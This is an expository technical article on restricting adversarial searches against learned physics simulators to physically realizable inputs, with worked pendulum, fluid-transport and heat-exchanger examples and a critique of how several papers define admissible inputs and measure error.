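# Restricting adversarial tests of learned simulators to physically realizable inputs

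## Learned simulators, adversarial search and what counts as realizable

A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts how a physical system evolves. Engineers train it on recordings of the system or on examples from a reference solver, a slower but more trusted computation such as a numerical solver for the equations of fluid flow or a quantum-chemistry calculation. The trained network returns in moments an answer that the reference solver might need hours to reach. Some learned simulators predict a system's next state from its present one. Others map a whole input function, such as the temperature along a wall, to a whole solution field. Papers also call learned simulators surrogates, neural operators (networks that map functions to functions) or, in robotics, world models, which also take the robot's action as input. To predict far ahead, a user repeatedly feeds the simulator its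 own output, producing a long prediction called a rollout.

An adversarial search optimizes over inputs to find those on which the learned simulator is most wrong. An unrestricted search often returns inputs that describe states no real system could be in, and errors on those inputs may not matter in practice. Researchers therefore restrict the search, and every restriction depends on some idea of which inputs are physically realizable.

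### Why people verify plans against a learned simulator

Engineers usually replace a reference solver with a learned simulator because the solver is too slow or takes too much computation. *Staying on the Attractor* (Dai, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) explains that simulating every active scale of a turbulent flow requires too much computation to be practical for most flows of engineering interest. Robot trials are slow and sometimes unsafe, and *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes world models as a substitute for them when engineers evaluate a robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions), improve that policy, or plan at run time.

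Some researchers want learned models to support formal proofs as well as predictions. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) certifies planned motions of a simulated quadcopter by computing a set that encloses every state the controlled vehicle could reach. It does this for both the textbook equations and a small network (three hidden layers of 64 units) trained on transitions from those equations. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) also trains a network to map state and action to next state, with extra weight on the dimensions most critical to safety, and prioritises verified safety over reward. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents in general should learn world models that can be formally analysed.

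A proof about a learned simulator establishes a property of the network, which the physical system may not share. Suppose a verifier shows that a drone's path stays at least 30 cm from a wall in the learned simulator. The real drone is sure to miss the wall only if the simulator's accumulated error stays below 30 cm along that path. Showing this requires a bound on the largest error along the path, but the error reported for a learned simulator is usually an average over a test set.

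### Average error and worst-case error

A simulator's worst-case error can be much larger than its average error. If its error is 100% on one in every 100,000 inputs and 1% on the rest, its average error is 1.001%, and a test on 1,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of including any of the bad ones.

Theoretical results support this. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) examines how fast any learning method can be guaranteed to improve with the number of training samples N, over broad classes of operators that networks can represent efficiently. For the root-mean-square error, the best possible guarantee shrinks no faster than about N to the power −1/2, so halving it takes at least four times the data. For the largest error over a compact set of inputs, no method can guarantee a rate of N to the power −a for any positive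 a, however small. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (2022) shows that a method able to recover every seven-layer network with 15 inputs to within 1/1024 everywhere would need more samples than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. By contrast, mean-square accuracy needs a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. Both results concern the hardest members of a class, so a simulator of a well-behaved system may do much better, but its average error does not show whether it does.

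In *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) simulated neural operators that run partly on optical hardware, and varied 32 alignment and fabrication settings within their tolerances. In all 120 models, a search found a setting with a larger error than any of 1,000 random ones, by a factor of 1.06 to 2.71. The search used far more evaluations, but random sampling with the same number of evaluations still found a smaller maximum error in all 24 models where they tried it. In 11 heat-exchanger models, the error in mean pressure exceeded 1% at the setting found by search but at none of the random settings. They varied the hardware and left the inputs clean, so these factors do not carry over to input searches. For inputs as for hardware, though, random testing estimates how often the error exceeds a threshold, and search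 gives a lower bound on how large it can get.

Rare errors in a learned simulator matter more when a planner chooses the inputs than when they are random, because the planner searches for the actions with the most favourable predicted outcome. Tian, Wen and Li found in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) that a longer search can favour actions whose outcome the model gets wrong.

### The search as an optimization problem

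Write f for the learned simulator, S for the reference solver and x for an input. The search is then

maximize ‖f(x) − S(x)‖ over all x in A,

where the double bars measure the size of the difference, for instance its root mean square over a grid, and A is the admissible set, the inputs that the search may return. Both terms use the same x, so the right answer has to be recomputed whenever the search changes the input.

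Sun (2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, defines the admissible set as a ball containing all inputs within a distance ε of a chosen starting input. Each step of the standard search uses the gradient to find the direction in which the error grows fastest, moves the input that way, and returns it to the ball if it has left. On one input for the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern viscous flow, the search raised the loss from 34.82 to 263.9. Where gradients are unavailable, a search can instead breed a population of candidate inputs and keep those with the largest prediction errors.

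An input x in the ball is close to a valid input but may not be physically realizable. For example, a small change to a smooth temperature profile can alternate between hot and cold from one grid point to the next, a pattern that heat conduction would erase almost at once. *StablePDENet* (2026) therefore requires perturbed inputs to be physically admissible and limits the size of the perturbation. The size limit is easy to write down, but the physical condition is harder because its meaning varies between papers.

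### Four meanings of "realizable"

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026), for example, describes its perturbations as satisfying all physical constraints, which it lists as sensor readings within calibration ranges, boundary conditions that respect conservation laws, and inputs consistent with normal operating variability. The first constraint concerns instruments, the second physics, and the third past data. It helps to distinguish four conditions.

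An input can obey the physical constraints, meaning the equations and limits that hold for every state of the system, without being a state that occurs. In an incompressible fluid, for example, one constraint is that as much fluid must flow into each small volume as flows out. Dai and colleagues call a velocity field "solver-compatible" when the reference solver can start from it, and "admissible" when it could be a state of the flow. Many fields are solver-compatible but not admissible. Their "admissible" is close to "realizable" and is unrelated to the set A.

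One condition for counting an input as realizable is that it resembles the data. This condition is popular because a statistical model can score resemblance without any physics, but the score can be wrong in either direction. A once-a-century flood is physically possible but looks like nothing on record. A video frame of a robot arm can look ordinary even though the arm's last command could not have produced it. Liu and colleagues separate "state plausibility", which they learn from videos without action records, from "action reachability", which is whether the step from one state to the next agrees with the action taken. They note that world models often produce futures that look plausible but don't match the action.

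An input is reachable if some allowed sequence of actions leads to it from an allowed starting state, which is a stricter requirement than agreement with one action. Scores computed from data are a poor substitute for showing this. In *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?*, Or (2026) altered either the positions or the commands in 5,250 short recordings of a robot pusher and tried to distinguish them from 700 unaltered ones. A score for unusually abrupt positions did little better than chance (0.592 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while a score for disagreement with a learned model of the motion reached 0.982. However, every alteration broke the match between command and position, which is the kind of error the second score detects, and Or does not claim that any of the scores guarantees physical feasibility.

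Finally, an input may arise in the simulator's own rollouts. The real system might never reach such a state, but the learned simulator will receive it in ordinary use. Dai and colleagues collect these states for turbulence, where small errors carry a rollout off the attractor, the set of states the real flow keeps visiting.

Strictly, an input is realizable if the real system could reach it, given its laws, its starting states and its actuators (the motors, valves and other devices that act on it). An input's resemblance to data is some evidence that it is realizable, but its appearance in a learned simulator's rollout is no evidence.

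### A pendulum seen in two frames

A learned simulator of a rigid pendulum, with a 1 kg bob at the end of a light 1 m rod, might take two successive angles, 0.05 s apart, and predict the next one. A search that can set both angles freely will soon try a pair that differ by 1 radian. Each angle is unremarkable alone, but together they imply an average speed of 1/0.05 = 20 radians per second.

Energy conservation prevents a free pendulum released from rest from turning 1 radian between consecutive frames. The bob, of mass m, can fall by at most twice the rod's length L, so its kinetic energy ½mL²ω² is at most 2mgL, and its angular speed ω is at most √(4g/L), about 6.3 rad/s. It therefore turns through at most 0.31 radians between frames. The learned simulator's prediction for the 1-radian pair may be absurd, but such a pendulum cannot produce that pair.

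A motor can make the pair of frames possible. A torque of about 800 newton-metres would carry the bob from rest through 1 radian in a single frame. A far weaker motor can build up speed slowly. Without friction, a motor that always applies 2 newton-metres in the direction of motion adds 2 joules per radian, so it takes 100 radians, about sixteen turns, to supply the 200 joules that the bob carries at 20 rad/s. Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, a standard test problem for control methods, has this same torque limit but also limits the speed to 8 rad/s. Two frames then differ by at most 0.4 radians, which makes the pair impossible again. Whether these two numbers describe a realizable input depends on the motor, the speed limit and the time allowed, none of which appears in the input.

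The other meanings of "realizable" classify inputs differently in the same example. If the training data contain only swings of up to 30 degrees, no two consecutive frames differ by more than about 0.08 radians. A pair 0.25 radians apart at the bottom of the swing is unlike anything in the data, but a free pendulum released from slightly above the horizontal will produce it. If the network's predicted angle is wrong by 1 radian, the next input in the rollout contains a jump of about that size, which the free pendulum could not make.

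### Four ways to impose a restriction

Optimization researchers have long had to keep candidate solutions within bounds. *Infeasibility and structural bias in Differential Evolution* (Caraffini, Kononova and Corne, 2019) lists the standard techniques, and adversarial searches use similar ones.

- Search in other coordinates, chosen so that every candidate is valid. For the free pendulum, the search could vary the release angle and the time since release, and compute both frames from the equation of motion.
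- Project back after each step, replacing an invalid candidate with a nearby valid one. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, do something similar at the end of the search, with a logic solver that alters features until every rule holds or the permitted change runs out.
- Penalize violations by subtracting from the objective a term that grows with them. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) combines such a term with a repair after each step, and *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) adjusts the weights of its penalties as the search proceeds.
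- Filter afterwards, searching freely and discarding whatever fails a realizability check. Caraffini and colleagues warn that throwing candidates away, which their algorithms do during the search, wastes computation and can easily end with no result.

A penalty still allows a violation when the increase in the simulator's error outweighs the penalty. The other techniques can enforce a rule exactly, but only if someone has written it down.

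### Spurious failures and missed failures

Let R be the set of inputs that are realizable in the strict sense. Nobody has an exact description of R for a complicated system, so A, the set the search is allowed to explore, is an approximation and can be wrong in two ways. A spurious failure is a large error on an input in A but outside R, which no real system could occupy. A missed failure is a large error on an input in R but outside A, which the search could not find.

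Shrinking A can remove spurious failures only by excluding unrealizable inputs, and it can add missed failures only by excluding realizable ones. With the pendulum, a search might limit the jump between the two frames. The effects of different limits, judged by jump size alone, are as follows.

| Largest jump allowed | Free pendulum | Motor-driven pendulum, at most 8 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Spurious failures possible above 0.31 rad | Spurious failures possible above 0.40 rad |
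| 0.40 rad | Spurious failures possible from 0.31 to 0.40 rad | Limit fits |
| 0.31 rad | Limit fits | Failures from 0.31 to 0.40 rad missed |
| 0.08 rad (as in the data) | Failures from 0.08 to 0.31 rad missed | Failures from 0.08 to 0.40 rad missed |

Even where the limit fits, it is crude. A free pendulum released from rest moves at no more than 4.4 rad/s, or about 0.22 radians per frame, when the rod is horizontal, so a flat limit of 0.31 still admits impossible pairs in the upper half of the circle. A limit that varied with the angle would exclude these pairs without excluding any possible ones. Better knowledge of the system can reduce spurious failures without causing more real ones to be missed, but simply allowing fewer inputs cannot be relied on to do so.

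Sheatsley and colleagues encountered both errors, admitting invalid inputs and excluding valid ones, in data on network intrusions and phishing, where the constraints come from protocols rather than physics. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard methods broke those constraints. The group learned the rules from data by starting with every possible rule and deleting any that an observation violated. They also proved that learned rules strict enough to exclude every invalid input would admit only the training data, so a search under those rules could find nothing new. They therefore chose the most permissive rules they could learn. In one experiment, enforcing the rules restored the model's accuracy by 34%. The rules may have removed only attacks that nobody could carry out, or they may also have excluded some feasible ones.

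A spurious failure is also easier to notice than a missed one, because the search returns the input that produced it, and an engineer can examine that input and reject it. When a search over too small a set misses a failure, it ends with a low maximum error, which is the same result that a search over the right set gives when the simulator is accurate.

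## Small fluid-transport models searched with a constraint solver

An adversarial search can overlook failures even inside its admissible set. For a small enough network, a constraint solver can determine whether any input in the set causes one. Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026), in *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*, applied one to ten learned simulators of a chemical dissolved in moving fluid. The chemical's concentration u follows the equation

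∂u/∂t + v ∂u/∂x = D ∂²u/∂x² − λu,

in which the flow carries the chemical along at speed v, diffusion spreads it at a rate set by D, and a reaction destroys it at rate λ. The domain is periodic, so whatever leaves at one end re-enters at the other. Each simulator takes the concentrations at N equally spaced points, with N equal to 8, 16 or 32, and predicts the later ones.

The search checked the simulators' predictions against two laws that every correct answer obeys, rather than against a reference solver. The average concentration (the "mass") cannot rise, because the reaction only removes chemical, and no concentration can become negative. Any violation is an error, so the search can find errors without computing the right answer. A simulator can obey both laws and still be inaccurate, for example by always predicting zero.

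### Turning the network into linear inequalities

All ten simulators are Fourier neural operators, a common design that works partly on waves instead of grid values. The calculation runs as follows.

1. At each grid point, the network multiplies the concentration by learned weights and adds constants, which gives H numbers per point (here H = 2).
2. A Fourier transform splits each row of N numbers into waves. The network rescales some of the waves by learned weights, drops the rest, and adds the result back up into N numbers.
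3. The network adds a weighted sum of the numbers that were at the same point before step 2, plus a constant.
4. If there is another layer, a ReLU unit replaces each negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with new weights.
5. A final weighted sum at each point gives the predicted concentration.

Once the grid and the weights are fixed, step 2 is linear, meaning the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs, so a single matrix can replace it. Baheri and Laguna Peralta built this matrix one column at a time, recording the output for an input with 1 at one position and 0 everywhere else. On random inputs, the matrix's output matched the original code's to within 10⁻¹⁵.

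Six of the simulators have one layer and no ReLU units, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The other four have one layer of ReLU units, each of which is either on (passing its number through) or off (returning zero). For any fixed combination of on and off units, each output is again a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the inputs that produce that combination are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. The network is therefore piecewise linear, and it is hard to search because it can have so many pieces. A grid of 8 points needs 16 ReLU units, which allow up to 65,536 combinations, and a grid of 32 points needs 64 units, which allow up to about 2 × 10¹⁹.

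### What each answer proves

The Z3 solver searches for values that satisfy three groups of constraints at once: the input lies in the admissible set, the network's formulas give the output for that input, and the output violates the physical law.

"Satisfiable" means that such numbers exist, and Z3 returns them. Anyone can check the answer by running the network on that input, as Baheri and Laguna Peralta did for every violation. "Unsatisfiable" means that none of the infinitely many inputs in the admissible set breaks the law. If Z3 runs out of time, it has not established either result.

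An "unsatisfiable" answer from the solver applies to a model computed with exact real numbers, but computers round. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) warn in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that such proofs may not hold for the model as computed with rounding, and they cite an algorithm that searches for inputs on which the proofs fail.

### A slope limit of 15

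The admissible set consists of all rows of concentrations u₁, …, u_N that satisfy

0 ≤ uᵢ ≤ 5, |uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ| ≤ 15/N and |u₁ − u_N| ≤ 15/N.

For the positivity law, the lower limit is 0.1 instead of 0. The last condition applies the neighbour rule across the periodic ends.

If the domain has length 1, neighbouring points are 1/N apart, so a change of at most 15/N between them means a slope of at most 15 on any grid. Climbing from 0 to 5 therefore takes at least 5/15, or a third, of the domain (slightly more on the actual grids, for example 3 of the 8 steps when N = 8). A profile that starts at 0, reaches 5 and returns to 0 needs at least two thirds of the domain, and its average concentration over the whole domain is at least 1.67.

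The slope limit allows gentle variations in a background concentration, chemicals that have had a long time to spread, and narrow plumes if they are dilute. A bell-shaped plume satisfies the limit when its standard deviation is at least 0.04 times its peak, so the minimum standard deviation is 4% of the domain for a peak of 1 and 20% for a peak of 5.

Recent spills are much steeper. Jobson's *Prediction of Traveltime and Longitudinal Dispersion in Rivers and Streams* uses dye measurements from American rivers to estimate how a sudden release spreads. The first trace of dye reaches a given place in about 89% of the time the peak takes. In one worked example, a truck spills 6,000 kg of a chemical 15 km upstream of a town's water intake, and the peak reaches the intake after 15.8 hours. At a steady flow speed, the leading edge is then about 1.9 km ahead of the peak. In a model of the 17 km from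 the spill to the leading edge, the concentration climbs from zero to its peak in 11% of the domain. The slope limit allows a rise of only about 1.65 over that distance, a third of the permitted range. By the same formulas, when the peak had travelled only 1.5 km, it was about six times as high and the front was a tenth as long, so the front was about 60 times as steep.

An extreme case is a step, where the concentration jumps from one value to another. Steps are standard test inputs for transport equations. *BEACONS* (2026), which builds neural solvers with bounded errors, includes one in its tests. On a fine grid, the slope limit excludes any step of noticeable size.

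The set also contains profiles that are far from smooth, because the limit on slope still allows the slope to reverse at every point. With N = 8, neighbouring values may differ by 1.875, so concentrations that alternate between 0 and 1.875 around the ring are admissible. Diffusion flattens this sawtooth 16 times as fast as it flattens a single wave spanning the domain, and a real flow seems unlikely to produce one.

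### What the solver found

Z3 gave these answers for the ten simulators, which have between 85 and 117 parameters each.

| Simulators | Law | Proved | Violation found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 without ReLU | Mass cannot rise | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 without ReLU | No negative values | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 with ReLU | Mass cannot rise | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 with ReLU | No negative values | 0 | 1 | 3 |

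A mass violation counted only if the average concentration rose by more than 0.05, and Z3 found rises ranging from 0.12 to 0.64. The two positivity proofs took 0.1 seconds on the 8-point grid and 2.3 seconds on the 16-point grid.

Baheri and Laguna Peralta compared Z3 with 5,000 random smooth inputs and with a gradient search restarted from ten random points. Z3 found the largest mass violation on seven of the ten simulators. Its violations there were 1.1 to 1.6 times as large as the gradient search's and 1.2 to 2.5 times as large as those from random testing. Its advantage was clearest on the simulators without ReLU units, where finding the worst input is a standard linear optimization problem. On those with ReLU units, the gradient search did about as well or better, finding violations of 0.58 to 0.66 compared with 0.12 to 0.64 for Z3.

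The gradient search also found negative outputs on all four simulators with ReLU units, including the three on which Z3 timed out. Together, the two methods settled the positivity question for every simulator. Eight violate positivity, and Z3 proved that the other two satisfy it on the stated set, which gradient search could not have done.

The violations are weak evidence about the simulators that engineers use. Baheri and Laguna Peralta left the hidden layers at random values and fitted only the final layer, to 500 examples. They also varied v, D and λ between examples without giving these values to the network, so it could learn only an average response. A full-sized operator with 128 grid points and 32 numbers per point would need a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in each layer, which they consider far beyond what Z3 can handle.

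### A correct proof of the wrong claim

Both positivity proofs assume a concentration of at least 0.1 everywhere. Clean water has a concentration of zero, so the proofs do not cover a spill into a clean river. Negative predictions are also most likely where the concentration is already low. A simulator that subtracted 0.08 from every value would pass the same test, since its lowest output would be 0.02, but it would predict −0.08 wherever the water was clean. The proof would be correct for concentrations of at least 0.1, but it would not show that the simulator never predicts negative concentrations.

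If the admissible set contains every realizable input and some unrealizable ones, a violation may be spurious, but a proof still holds for every realizable input. A proof does not cover realizable inputs that the set omits. The slope limit has both faults, since it admits the sawtooth and excludes the recent spill. The mass violations are less affected than the proofs because, under the equation, mass cannot rise from any non-negative starting profile, even an implausible one.

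A more accurate set would help, but without an exact description of the realizable inputs, any set is a substitute for them. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the most common substitute is a small region around each training example. Other choices are the operating ranges of the sensors or the outputs of a generative model trained on the data. A proof over any of these sets is relevant only to the extent that the set matches the realizable inputs.

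The claim can also be wrong if the solver checks an inaccurate description of the network. To handle larger grids, Baheri and Laguna Peralta replaced the Fourier step with a constant computed from one reference input. In the altered network, each predicted concentration depends only on the input at the same point, so nothing moves along the channel. Z3 proved positivity for all eight altered networks in at most 2.2 seconds, but these proofs do not apply to the originals. Z3 also found four mass violations in the altered networks, but one fell below the 0.05 threshold when they ran the original.

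A similar mismatch can arise in the property itself. *Poisson-GENERIC Neural Operators* (2026) describes networks that conserve energy by construction. One version, which also learned the formula for energy, conserved the learned quantity to within 10⁻⁸, but the physical energy of the simulated wave grew twelve-fold in ten frames.

### Limiting each point or limiting the waves

*StablePDENet* constrains the change made to a known input rather than the whole input, and uses two sets of allowed changes. In the pointwise set, each sampled value may move by up to ε, independently of its neighbours. In the band-limited set, the change must be a sum of the first ten sine waves that fit the domain, and the overall size of its coefficients may be at most ε times that of the original input's coefficients.

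The pointwise set allows rapid zigzags. The heat-conduction inputs are sampled at 101 points and typically have slopes of around 1, but moving alternate points up and down by 0.05 adds slopes of 10. The paper acknowledges this and calls the set a conservative stress test that is not meant to represent smooth measurement noise. The band-limited set excludes these zigzags and any other feature much narrower than a tenth of the domain, such as a sharp front. The search can still put the whole change into one wave. This is useful for the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady vibrations, because near resonance the true solution responds very strongly to a single wave.

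The following are the errors, relative to the size of the true solution, of a baseline simulator trained without adversarial inputs.

| Equation | Set | Unchanged input | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Pointwise | 1.2% | 54% | 106% |
| Poisson | Pointwise | 6.6% | 791% | 1,560% |
| Burgers | Pointwise | 6.4% | 43% | 89% |
| Helmholtz, away from resonance | Ten sine waves | 33% | 35% | 37% |

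The striking contrast cannot be attributed to the choice of set alone. The Helmholtz simulator solves a different equation, receives wave coefficients instead of sampled values, and was already wrong by a third on unchanged inputs. No equation was tested with both sets. The heat results suggest that roughness played a part. Per unit of change in the input, the true solution changed by 0.11 and the baseline's prediction by 9.6, as expected if the search had found fine ripples that conduction quickly erases but the network does not.

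When placed around a smooth input, neither set contains inputs with a large jump. *StablePDENet* separately tests its adversarially trained network on a starting temperature with a jump, which was absent from the training data. The network predicted the result more accurately than the baseline, but the test used one chosen profile and did not search over profiles with jumps.

### Inputs between the grid points

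Z3's proofs cover values at grid points, but a physical concentration also has values in between. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) gives an example with 8 grid points, in which a sine wave is perturbed by a ripple that is zero at every grid point and rises to 0.2 between them. A check on the grid detects no change, but the operator's output on the full function shifts by 0.1 everywhere. A slope limit of 15 would not exclude the ripple, because the slope of the sine wave plus the ripple never exceeds about 11.3.

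Their method instead computes upper and lower limits on the output that hold at every position, for every function in the admissible set. Because it evaluates the input only at certain points, it needs limits on how fast the input can vary between them. For two one-dimensional equations, the set contains functions within 0.001 of one chosen curve, with slopes up to 12.6 and second derivatives up to 121. The limit on second derivatives rules out the rapid reversals of slope that Baheri and Laguna Peralta's set allows. Their set, however, spans the whole range from 0 to 5, while this one surrounds a single curve. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies related bounds to another type of neural operator, with inputs given as intervals.

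Across four test problems, the tightest output ranges that Hsiang and colleagues proved were 1.4 to 7.5 times as wide as the ranges they found by sampling. The proven ranges widen exponentially as layers are added, so they certified properties of the prediction from only one fixed input for a weather model with 572.5 million parameters and for 25-step rollouts of a chaotic equation. For some equations they can also bound the error on a fixed input without knowing the true solution. On a one-dimensional Poisson problem the bound was 0.016 and the actual error 0.003, but on a nearly resonant Helmholtz problem the bound was 18 and the actual error 0.0007.

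## Heat-exchanger models attacked within sensor limits

When a learned simulator runs on live sensor readings, an adversarial search can be restricted to readings within the sensors' normal ranges. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* applies this restriction to simulators of a heat exchanger, a channel in which a hot wall warms a flowing fluid. The search could change at most 10 of a simulator's 102 inputs, yet it moved one simulator's prediction by 63%. To judge whether the simulator failed, we would need to know whether the exchanger could be in the state that the changed inputs describe, and what the correct prediction for that state would be.

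### The exchanger and the search

Two of the inputs are the velocity and temperature of the fluid at the inlet. The other 100 are values of the heat flux, the heat entering through each square metre of wall per second, at points along the wall. Each simulator uses these inputs to predict the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points. None of the outputs is a temperature, so the results give no direct evidence about undetected overheating, one of the dangers named in the paper.

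The researchers ran a fluid-dynamics solver 1,546 times, with each run taking 45 to 90 minutes. They set aside 310 runs for testing and trained four neural operator designs on the rest. MIMONet joins features of the inputs and of the position in one network, while NOMAD multiplies them together. S-DeepONet processes the 100 heat-flux values in sequence, and POD-DeepONet builds each predicted field from 32 fixed patterns. All four had an average error of about 1.5% on the test runs.

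For each test case, an evolutionary search chose 1, 3, 5 or 10 input values to change and picked new ones. Each new value had to lie within one standard deviation of the training mean, which allowed velocities from 4.25 to 4.77 m/s, temperatures from 275.4 to 309.4 K, and heat fluxes from 6,285 to 18,891 watts per square metre. A search succeeded if it moved the prediction by more than a set threshold. The success rates below are for a threshold of 30%.

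| Design | 1 input changed | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | Random changes (1 to 10 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 36.1% | 0.3–0.6% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 47.7% | 62.3% | 0–1.6% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 0.6–8.7% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.3–8.7% |

Changing one input moved the prediction by more than 10% in 87% of test cases for NOMAD and in all test cases for the other designs. It moved the prediction by more than 20% in 52 to 71% of cases, depending on the design, and never by more than 40%. Changing three inputs moved S-DeepONet's prediction by more than 40% in 78% of cases, and changing ten did so in 99%. For NOMAD, changing ten inputs moved the prediction that far in 17% of cases.

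These figures do not fit the paper's headline claim that changing fewer than 1% of the inputs raises the error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. One input out of 102 is just under 1%, so reaching an error of 63% must have required changing at least three inputs.

The random baseline is a weak comparison because the researchers tried only 50 random changes per test input, while a one-input search could make up to 6,000 predictions. A random one-input change has a 1 in 102 chance of altering the velocity, so all 50 miss it about 61% of the time. The low success rates of random changes therefore do not show that the damaging changes are strange. Success also depended on the search method. With three changes to S-DeepONet's inputs, a gradient search succeeded on 6% of test inputs and the evolutionary search on 94%, but with ten changes to NOMAD's inputs, the gradient search succeeded on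 82% and the evolutionary search on 66%.

### A spike in a smooth heat flux

The paper describes its changed inputs as conditions that could realistically occur in the exchanger. For the heat flux, this is wrong. In every solver run, the flux at distance z along a wall of length H is

q(z) = q_max sin(πz/H),

with a peak q_max between 8,000 and 20,000 watts per square metre. The peak fixes all 100 values. Two profiles with different peaks differ everywhere except at the very ends, where both are zero, so changing ten values or fewer can never turn one real profile into another. The limit on the number of changes excludes every realistic change in heating and leaves only spikes and dents in a smooth curve.

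The range limit still allows spikes because it is the same at every point of the wall. In the first and last tenth of the wall, the real flux stays below 6,285 even when the peak is at its highest, so every value the search may insert there is too high. S-DeepONet's most damaging changes clustered at the last three points, where the real flux never exceeds about 2,000. A wall with separately controlled heaters might produce something like a spike, but the exchanger in the data has no such wall.

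The paper gives two arguments that the changed inputs resemble the training data. The first is that they lie within the data's convex hull, which would mean that some weighted average of training examples reproduces them. But a weighted average of sine profiles with different peaks is another sine profile, so no average reproduces a spike. The second uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the mean, given how the inputs vary together. The paper calculates this distance as if the inputs varied independently, but the 100 flux values rise and fall in exact proportion. A test that used their true correlations would flag a single value that broke this proportion.

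A search for failures on real states of this exchanger needs to vary only the velocity, the temperature and the peak flux. Computing the 100 flux values from the peak would rule out every spike and allow the changes in heating that the limit of ten forbids. The search could also include velocities of 4.0 to 4.25 and 4.77 to 5.0 m/s, which the one-standard-deviation limit excludes even though they make up nearly half of the operating range.

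### Faulty reading or real state

A spiked profile can still reach the simulator if the sensor readings are wrong, even though the exchanger itself hasn't changed. The paper assumes this case, in which someone has already corrupted the readings. A changed input can therefore mean either that the exchanger's state has changed or that only the readings have, and the correct answer is different in each case.

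| The changed input is | Correct answer | Question that the search addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty reading | The solver's answer for the original state | How far can bad readings mislead the operator? |
| A real state | The solver's answer for the new state | How wrong is the simulator about the exchanger? |

Range limits are a sensible restriction for faulty readings, because a simple alarm can catch a value outside the range. A flux spike within those limits is therefore a fair test input. Forecasters have a similar reason for limiting changes to the size of their observation errors.

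Even a perfect simulator can fail this test. If the velocity sensor reads 4.7 m/s when the fluid is moving at 4.3 m/s, the reference solver will also return the flow for 4.7 m/s. Adding a second velocity sensor would help with this error, unlike improving the simulator.

With flux spikes, the simulator probably does add to the harm. Raising the last three flux values to the top of their range adds only about 6% to the total heat for a profile with an average peak. In the successful three-input searches that changed only flux values, S-DeepONet's prediction changed by 43% on average. The solver's output would probably change much less, though the researchers did not run it on a spiked profile. They attribute the effect to S-DeepONet's design. It processes the flux values in order and bases its prediction on its internal state after the last one, so late values have a large influence.

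The two kinds of change also explain the result of the anomaly test, which flags predictions more than three standard deviations from the usual predictions on the test set. Every successful one-input change passed, which the paper calls the most dangerous case. But on MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet, all of those changes were to the inlet velocity or temperature, as were 79% of those on S-DeepONet. Changing either one leaves the sine profile intact and gives an ordinary operating condition, for which a correct prediction should also look ordinary. With three changed inputs, which nearly always included flux values, between 0 and 28% of the successes passed. With five or more, at most 1.3% did, so the test caught nearly all of the largest movements.

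### Three ways to measure the damage

Sun distinguishes three quantities that a search can maximize. Here x is the original input and x′ is the changed input. As before, f is the simulator and S is the solver.

- The output change, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖, compares the simulator's two predictions.
- The distance from the old answer, ‖f(x′) − S(x)‖, compares the new prediction with the correct answer for the original input.
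- The true error, ‖f(x′) − S(x′)‖, is the quantity in the earlier definition of the search, with the correct answer recomputed for the changed input.

Suppose the pressure drop along a channel is 10v² pascals when the fluid moves at v metres per second, so it is 160 Pa at 4 m/s and 250 Pa at 5 m/s. The search raises the velocity from 4 to 5 m/s, and three simulators respond as follows.

| Simulator | Prediction at 4 m/s | Prediction at 5 m/s | Output change | Distance from old answer | True error |
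|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 161 | 252 | 91 | 92 | 2 |
| Perfect | 160 | 250 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Constant | 161 | 161 | 0 | 1 | 89 |

The accurate simulator has a true error under 1%, but it appears to fail by more than half of the original pressure drop when measured by output change or by distance from the old answer. The constant simulator looks almost flawless on both measures, although its prediction is 89 Pa too low. Only the true error ranks the simulators correctly as models of the channel. If the 5 m/s is a faulty reading, however, the distance from the old answer is the right measure because it is the operator's actual error.

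### The reference in the heat-exchanger study

The heat-exchanger search maximized the output change, which *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* defines as the difference between the simulator's new and old predictions, divided by the size of the old one. This formula does not use the solver, whereas the 1.5% is an error measured against the solver, so the reported rise from 1.5% to as much as 63% compares two different quantities. The output change is a reasonable measure of how far faulty readings move a prediction, because the original predictions were close to correct. It has the fault shown in the example if it is used to measure the simulator's error on a new state.

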